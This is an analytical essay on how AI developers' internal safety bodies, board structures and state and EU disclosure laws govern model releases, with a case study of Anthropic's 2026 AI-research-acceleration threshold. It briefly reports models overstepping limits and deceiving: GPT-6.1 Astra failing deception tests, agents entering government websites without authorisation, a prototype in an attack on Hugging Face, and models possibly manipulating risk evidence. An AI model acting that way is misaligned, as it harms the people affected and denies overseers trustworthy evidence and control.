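| OpenAI's SSC | Can halt a release | Nobody named | Presumably the nonprofit's board | No known jobs; shares not stated | Oversees development, with no explicit power to halt it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects most directors; must approve certain Risk Reports | Employees, over one board seat; the board can amend its powers under the safety policy | Trustees elect their successors; removal rules unpublished | No jobs; rules meant to exclude financial interests | Some high-risk models, through Risk Reports |
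| Google DeepMind's councils | Advice; in early 2025, some could approve response plans | Not stated | Not stated | Known members held senior jobs | One council reviewed research projects |
| Google's Launch Review forum | Approves releases | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only Anthropic's trust, among the bodies compared here, has members who choose their own successors. But the trustees are removed from the work on the models, since they ordinarily see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. OpenAI has a similar problem. Its SSC can stop a model but consists of a few part-time directors, and the SAG, which reads the test results for every model the framework covers, cannot stop any of them. Such distance is hard to avoid because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it.

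The column on internal use contains the most worrying gaps. OpenAI reviews major internal agents and can also schedule an early review during training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. But a research prototype running in a test environment, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, might not count as deployed. OpenAI's staff would schedule an early review only if they foresaw the danger.

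### The case against internal bodies

Sceptics argue that these bodies cannot restrain a company. Members will rarely refuse, because they depend on management, management controls the information they see, and delay is costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues more broadly that private companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own increasingly powerful models, and calls trusting them with that judgment "negligent and naive". If that is right, a committee inside such a company would need strong protection to do better.

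#### Dependence on management

The SAG is the clearest example of dependence, because a member who objected to a flagship model could be off the group within about a year without anyone having to give a reason.

Only OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit may remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaign worries that investors could use this power against directors who put the mission ahead of returns. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, does not sit on the company's board. Most of the other known members probably do, but losing that seat would not remove them from the SSC, which is a committee of the nonprofit.

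The attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties. The training should help directors who are unsure which duties apply, but it will do little about those who understand their duties and still want to please investors.

Defenders of internal bodies can reply that management also depends on the people who serve on them. A company would struggle to replace a respected scientist who resigned over a release, and customers and regulators would want to know why the scientist had left. Insiders also know which engineer to ask when a test result looks odd. This reply works best for someone like Jared Kaplan, the co-founder last known to be Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because an ordinary employee in the same post would have less leverage.

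Anthropic recognizes that a chief executive can be part of the risk. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers limit how far insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can bypass the rules on internal use. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. An officer who answered to the chief executive would find it hard to enforce such a limit, and Anthropic does not say whom its RSO answers to.

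#### Control of information

Directors learn about models mainly from executives, who learn from staff whose work they organise. For example, Constantin reported that the work of OpenAI's Preparedness team was now split across existing teams. The reorganisation is disputed, but whether or not the team still exists, management decided who would gather the evidence that the SAG and the SSC rely on.

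Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded that an outside review had not attributed Altman's dismissal to concerns about product safety, but his response does not settle whether Toner's account of what the board was told is right.

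The bodies do have ways to bypass management. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings, the SAG can consult outside experts, and at least 200 Anthropic employees see each full Risk Report. OpenAI also has to answer to state officials. According to Not For Private Gain, senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general at least quarterly, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. Officials could then notice if the two groups gave different accounts of the same model. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that under state law its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

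These channels help only someone who already has a question. A director can ask why a score fell between two versions of a model, but can't ask about a test that nobody ran.

AI systems may make it harder for a safety committee to get reliable evidence. Anthropic warns that once these systems can automate research, they might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers then consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect. Even an honest chief executive could mislead a safety committee by passing on evidence that the models had manipulated.

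#### The cost of delay

Sceptics are right that delay hurts developers. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tightening security after the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of its research workloads were still on hold at the time. When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, a day before its annual developer conference, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, as Jackson notes.

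Competition affects even the safety rules, since Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework both allow for arguments based on what rivals are doing. If another developer releases a model past a High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the people who would judge whether OpenAI had met them are under pressure to release.

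A bad release can also cost a company money by bringing lawsuits, new laws and the loss of large customers. A company planning to go public has particular reason to avoid a scandal. An executive thinking only about money might therefore welcome a committee that catches a dangerous model before release.

Delaying a model's release mostly hurts the company, and does so immediately. But if a released model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection with the company, and the damage could far exceed anything a court could make it pay. A committee that weighed only the company's interests would therefore accept too much risk, even if it judged those interests correctly. This is a good reason to have trustees who own no shares, and to require OpenAI's directors to put the mission first on safety matters.

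#### How often they refuse

Events in 2026 seem to weaken the conclusion that refusals will be rare. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. According to Jackson, the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

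Companies do sometimes refuse to release their own models, but it is much harder to tell whether a safety body made them do it. NPR attributes the GPT-6.1 decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. The SAG may have recommended the delay, or the executives may have decided on it before the SAG met.

Altman had also been calling publicly for the industry to slow down, as had Dario Amodei before Anthropic delayed its newest model in November. The sceptics' argument, though, is about a chief executive who wants to press on. The best evidence on that is Kolter's testimony that the SSC formally requested two delays and that the company did not push back.

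The number of refusals is not enough to show whether a safety body can block a release. If a team knows that the SAG will reject a model with weak filters, it will fix the filters before the review, and the SAG will then approve almost everything, as would a group that never challenges management. Better evidence would be a case in which management wanted to release a model, the body objected, management argued back, and the release was still delayed, but no company has published a record of such a case.

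A narrower version of the sceptics' argument still holds. These bodies probably help a company that wants to be careful, by making sure someone reads the evidence and writes down a view. But nobody outside has yet seen one hold back a company determined to go ahead.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers have worried for decades about risk managers who lack independence. Many use the three lines model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. Managers who take risks, such as the head of a lending desk, are responsible for controlling those risks. A separate risk function sets limits and challenges the managers' judgments. An internal audit team checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors rather than to the chief executive.

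In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett applied that model to AI developers. He argued that it could reveal risks nobody was responsible for and help directors oversee management.

At OpenAI, the research and product teams would be the first line, and the SAG would belong to the second. Anthropic's arrangement fits less well. If Kaplan is still the RSO, the company's chief science officer is also its main risk officer, whereas a bank would normally have someone other than its head of lending oversee the checking of loans.

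Internal audit is the line of defense most obviously missing from the published safety frameworks. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not say who conducts them or whether the reviewers report to the board. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises an assessment of that document at least once a year, based on factors its legal department considers. Either could be a proper audit, but neither company promises that the reviewers will be independent of management.

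An internal auditor could take the last ten releases and check whether the SAG received all the test results, whether anyone changed a passing score after seeing the outcome, and whether objections reached the board. She could do this without judging whether a model could help make a pathogen. These checks would address part of the information problem without giving another group of employees a veto. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett suggests that auditors could also be a point of contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that audits slow work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognize bad practice. The last problem may be severe in a field where even specialists disagree about what a test shows.

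### What happened at banks with strong risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength of the risk functions at about 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives and earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, higher scores were also followed by less exposure to extreme losses.

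Who the officer reports to may also matter. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of the chief executive did significantly better in 2007 and 2008, measured by share returns and return on equity.

Neither result proves that the officers caused the difference, since cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Evidence on boards and their committees is less encouraging. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns. This was partly because independent boards raised more capital during the crisis, which protected creditors at shareholders' expense.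 That is arguably a point in the boards' favour if the concern is safety rather than share prices.

After the crisis, Congress required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, which made a more direct test possible. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They had not expected a reduction, because in their theory a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk it wants, which may not be less than before.

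The same could be true of an AI developer's committee, which would be unwelcome because the public wants less risk than the company does. The bank studies suggest that a risk officer's rank and reporting line may matter more than whether a committee exists. On that evidence, having Anthropic's RSO report to the board would be a better reform than adding another council at Google DeepMind. But the analogy is loose, because banks lose money often enough for researchers to measure their mistakes, and government supervisors can inspect their books. AI developers have not yet had a catastrophe that would show whose controls were stronger.

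### November 2023: a legal power that failed in use

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit controlled the business, and the directors had the legal right to dismiss him. They had told almost nobody in advance and gave little further explanation.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, Altman had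 a deal to return. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

OpenAI's directors could choose a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. They could use their power only if employees had nowhere better to go or believed the directors had good reasons. Neither condition held, because Microsoft offered the employees jobs and the directors barely explained their decision.

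A safety committee that tried to delay a model would not necessarily lose as the 2023 board did. A delay would disrupt the company much less than removing its chief executive. Employees would keep their jobs, and investors would lose weeks of revenue rather than the company's leader. A committee could also point to a failed test, whereas the 2023 directors had only a general complaint about Altman's honesty. If the outside review was right about why the board dismissed him, the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous release.

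The power to say no is connected to the power to remove people. If OpenAI's leadership ignored an order from the SSC, the nonprofit could go to court or replace the company's directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. Replacing the directors would repeat the fight of 2023, and the nonprofit's directors may be reluctant to do that. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, pointed out that the overlap between the two boards weakens this option further.

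Employees could also use their bargaining power to support a safety committee. People who threatened to resign to bring back a chief executive could do the same over a dangerous model, and the concerns of OpenAI's own researchers helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The SSC would be much harder to ignore if staff agreed with it and were willing to say so. That makes it more troubling that the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed last autumn say their former colleagues are afraid to speak.

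## What the law requires companies to disclose about these bodies

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their internal governance. New York's version of the law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union asks for more detail but lets companies give most of it to regulators only. None of these rules requires a safety body to have the power to stop a model, so a company can comply by describing a weak committee accurately and running it as described.

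### California: follow your own description

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, imposes its main duties on "large frontier developers" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

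Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, one of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". It must also describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally.

The governance item is about as vague as the sentence in the Seoul commitments. It does not require a company to explain who sits on a safety body, who appoints the members or who can overrule them. Unlike the Seoul commitments, however, the law allows a company to be sued if it does not follow the governance arrangements it describes. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

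For example, a company's framework might require a safety committee to approve every release, but the chief executive releases a model while the committee is still reading the test results. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, the company has broken its own framework and could face a penalty. If the company had promised only that the committee "provides input", and the members had sent a few comments, the same release would probably have been lawful.

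A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company the main duties cover. Penalties for several violations could add up, though, and most companies would not want to explain in court why they ignored their own safety committee.

SB 53 also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out or comply with their frameworks. It bans all frontier developers from making such statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

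The broader ban extends beyond the legal framework, so it may cover blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies. A company would take a serious legal risk if it announced that its committee had approved a model when the committee had objected. Writing "we concluded that the model was safe to release" without mentioning the committee would be much safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already write about their decisions this way.

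A company can still weaken a committee by changing its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to name whoever approved the release. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

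#### What staff can tell directors

The law gives directors one source of information that executives do not fully control. A large developer must let its safety staff report serious dangers or breaches of the law anonymously. At least once a quarter, the developer must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them.

This rule fits some of the bodies poorly. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law gives them no right to see the reports. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit, but OpenAI assigns compliance with the California law to a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC. Some of its members may receive the reports because of other positions they hold, but the law does not clearly entitle the committee to them.

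SB 53 also bans retaliation against safety staff who report such problems to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Like Anthropic's promise against retaliation, the ban does not clearly cover a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) who simply refuses to approve a model. It also does not cover employees who share concerns only with outside investigators such as METR.

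### The EU Code: four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show compliance by signing and following a voluntary code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so it would have to show compliance another way.

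The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is much more specific than SB 53 about internal governance. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, or a suitable independent council or board |
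| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research and product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including by assessing risks | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Advising the overseers on whether the company's risk management is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function or equivalent |

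This closely resembles the three lines model that banks use. The third responsibility is the hardest for AI developers to assign because many of their senior safety staff also direct research. If Jared Kaplan is still both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, he could own the risks but could not be the executive who monitors them, though Anthropic could give that job to someone else. xAI's published framework mentions "risk owners" but does not identify anyone who checks their work.

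The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared companies' published frameworks with the Code's fourth responsibility in November 2025. At least two of the frameworks did not mention internal or external audit.

Companies are presumed to separate research from monitoring, but a company can use a different arrangement if it suits its structure. Smaller companies can also use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single director.

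The Code requires management to ensure that the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. The Seoul signatories promised only "sufficient" resources. The Code's longer list is an improvement, because evaluators need computing power to test a model properly, and a committee without access to information has to rely on what executives tell it. But "appropriate" is nearly as flexible as "sufficient", and the Code sets no minimum for any of the four resources.

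### What European regulators see

Companies that sign the safety chapter must show the EU's AI Office a good deal that they can keep from the public.

| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | The full text, within five business days of the company approving it | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| A new model | A report, normally by the time the model goes on the market | A summary of the risk results and safeguards, under the same condition |
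| The decision to go ahead | A description of how the company made it, including any influence from outsiders | No specific requirement |
| Records of key decisions | On request | Nothing |

The company may delay the full model report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must provide an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. In the public summaries, it may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective.

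The description of the decision is the most valuable item for anyone studying these bodies. It could show a European official that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had recommended against a release, while the public read only that "we" had found the risk acceptable. But the Code does not expressly require the company to record objections or name the person who decided, so a vague description might be enough unless officials asked for more.

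Under these rules, some companies may also have told regulators about bodies they have not disclosed publicly. Mistral AI, for example, signed the Code but had no published safety framework in December 2025. If any of its models pose systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a framework that allocates responsibility for that risk.

The AI Office also needs enough skilled people to read what it receives. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also recommended a special channel for AI whistleblowers because they thought existing legal protections were too limited.

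According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model and recalling one. The Commission's power to recall a model is much stronger than anything in SB 53, but the Code does not require any internal body to have a similar power.

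### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more ambitious than California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the bill the legislature passed required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A safety body that objected to a release could have cited that prohibition, regardless of what the company's own framework required.

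Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and the amendments brought it closer to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

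Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amended act uses California's language for what a framework must contain, including the internal governance requirement. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

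The most important addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It can write rules for companies, possibly including new reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps require companies to disclose who approved a release and whether a safety body objected. Outsiders would then learn more about the SAG or Google's Launch Review forum than they can from anything California requires companies to disclose. The department also supervises banks, so it should be familiar with the problem of risk officers who lack independence.

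### Which bodies appear in the legal texts

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an example of a practice that the law would formalise. In December 2025, however, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 and other regulations, and said that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". It repeated this distinction in July 2026 when it described how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul.

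| Company | Text written or revised for the new laws | Bodies or roles it mentions | Where the company describes their powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | SAG, SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland | Mostly in the Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | None in Anthropic's own summaries of it | Mainly in the RSP |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Executive officers or their delegates, and the board | In the same text |
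| xAI | Frontier AI Framework | Unnamed "risk owners" | Nowhere |

SB 53 requires Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to describe the company's governance in some form. Anthropic's two summaries of the framework cover risks, tests, safeguards, security and incidents, but do not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The law's requirement that a company follow its framework may therefore not cover powers that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as the trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports.

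Suppose Anthropic released a dangerous model mainly because competitors already sold similar ones, and did not ask the trust to approve the Risk Report. It would have broken the RSP, but it would have broken SB 53's rule about following a framework only if the FCF also required the trust's approval. If Anthropic then falsely announced that the trustees had approved the report, it could face a penalty under the ban on false statements, even if only the RSP required their approval.

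California's attorney general could argue that the RSP is also a frontier AI framework under SB 53, whatever Anthropic calls it. The law defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP seems to fit. Anthropic could respond that it deals with SB 53 elsewhere, and could cite its statement in the RSP that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any legal one. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

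Anthropic has a good reason to keep the RSP separate from its legal framework. If every promise in the RSP could lead to a penalty, its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. A voluntary policy lets the company try unusual arrangements, such as the trust's veto, before anyone knows how well they work. But Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, and that protection is weakest for commitments a company leaves out of its legal framework. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to make its models acceptably safe whatever competitors did, which it was free to do because the RSP was voluntary.

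OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions the SAG and the SSC but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. If a court decided that this reference made the appendix part of the legal text, OpenAI could face a penalty for releasing a model without following the SAG's procedure. Otherwise, the law would cover only the few tasks that the Frontier Governance Framework gives the SAG.

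The document is also OpenAI's public summary of a separate framework for the EU. The AI Office should have the full version, which may say more about who decides.

### Accuracy without minimum powers

A law that penalizes companies for departing from what they say about their governance gives them a reason to say as little as possible. The published texts are consistent with this. OpenAI refers to "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and to continuing legal and compliance reviews. The governance sections of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are just as general. Some of this vagueness predates the laws, so the laws are probably not the only cause.

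Lawmakers could instead set minimum powers, for example by requiring companies to have an officer who reports to the board, or a committee that must approve each release. Two attorneys general set a precedent when they secured terms from OpenAI confirming that the SSC can halt a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures.

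Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's strategy as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. This is a sensible way to begin because nobody yet knows which arrangement for safety bodies works best. Even the evidence on bank risk committees, which researchers have studied for years, is mixed. But lawmakers would need to know how often safety bodies object and what happens when they do, and SB 53 does not require companies to report either.

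The first official summaries under SB 53, one on safety incidents and one on reports from employees, are due on 1 January 2027. Both will combine and anonymise the information, so they are unlikely to show whether any particular committee did its job.

Congress could also change these rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Wiley Rein noted in April 2026 that the Trump administration was promoting comprehensive federal legislation to replace differing state laws.

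## What outsiders can check: one threshold decision followed through

During 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace at which its models improve. In August it told the public that the speed-up was still less than twofold, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold. Between the two statements, the research organisation METR examined much of the company's private evidence. Outsiders therefore know more about this judgement than about most others under a safety framework, but they do not know who made it.

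### What counts as a doubling

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which mattered in 2026, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that meets three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in its best extended period before AI helped much. An extended period covers at least three generations of models.
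- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means making that gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

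Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which means researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

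The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year on some index, once gained 13 a year over three generations for reasons unrelated to AI, and now gain 21. The current rate is more than double the normal rate but less than double the earlier peak, which would be 26. This was a practical problem for Anthropic, which was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up.

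Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its August Risk Report. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose such changes and the board approves them, so outsiders at least know who was responsible for approving the new wording.

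### August: one estimate, two versions

METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous report on the subject, the February Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but did not think the report contained enough evidence to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose sample METR considered too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error it did not catch in its own review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and allowed for the expected changes in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

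Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on the 14th, covering the period to 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company wrote in the public version that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Readers could learn that the company was getting closer to the threshold, but not how close it was.

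The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

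METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what METR called its "early warning threshold" by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

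Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, and the company had a reason to think the real figure was lower. But no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR later estimated the figure at 1.9 using different data, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence could have supported either answer, so the result depended on the judgement of whoever chose the wording.

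The policy required chief executive Dario Amodei and the RSO to approve the report. They should also have received colleagues' comments on the draft, which might show whether anyone objected to "less than a factor of 2". At least 200 employees were entitled to the unredacted text and could have compared it with the redacted version. The public had to wait twelve weeks for METR to describe the difference.

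### November: the answer changes

Anthropic announced its new answer in the documents for its share sale.

| Date | What the public learned | What METR could see | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | The acceleration was less than twofold | The private report and its figures | The chief executive and the RSO, under the policy |
| 26 October | Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards | Extensive internal data | Unknown |
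| 2 November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | The data it had gathered by 29 October | Unknown |
| 9 November | Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold | An early version of the model, and some company information | Unknown |
| 10 November | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models | Some forecasts for future models, which Anthropic redacted | Unknown |
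| 2 December | Version 3.4 of the policy was still current | No new access reported | Not applicable |

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compared the relevant paragraph in all three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In the second, on 2 November, it conceded that this had already happened. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentioned the "new AI safety text" among the financial results.

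Anthropic filed the third version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 10 November. The company now wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports.

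One day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns the pace of progress across models rather than a single model. Independent tests partly support the assessment of Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step beyond Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

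Four days before the last filing, Cotra had already concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the position on 15 July, while she was looking at progress up to October, so the two views do not contradict each other.

The new determination is harder to check than the August estimate. METR and Anthropic could argue about the August figure because both had seen the data behind it. The new determination is about future models, so it depends on forecasts, and Zinner points out that METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not share. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

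It is also odd that such an important safety decision first appeared in a document for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. The RSP requires the company to discuss its thresholds in each Risk Report, but sets no deadline for announcing that the company has crossed one. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out important information, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to make this decision public.

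### What crossing the threshold requires

The consequences are less clear than the announcement suggests. A significantly redacted Risk Report needs an external review only if it covers a model that crosses the threshold. But in November the company decided that its rate of progress met the threshold, without saying that any existing model did. It could argue that it had no such model yet, so the requirement did not apply.

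That would be a strange reading, since a forecast of dangerous acceleration is a good reason to want an outside opinion early. Anthropic may well commission a review anyway. The trust can also require a review by asking for one, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported after the August report came out that the trust had not asked. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

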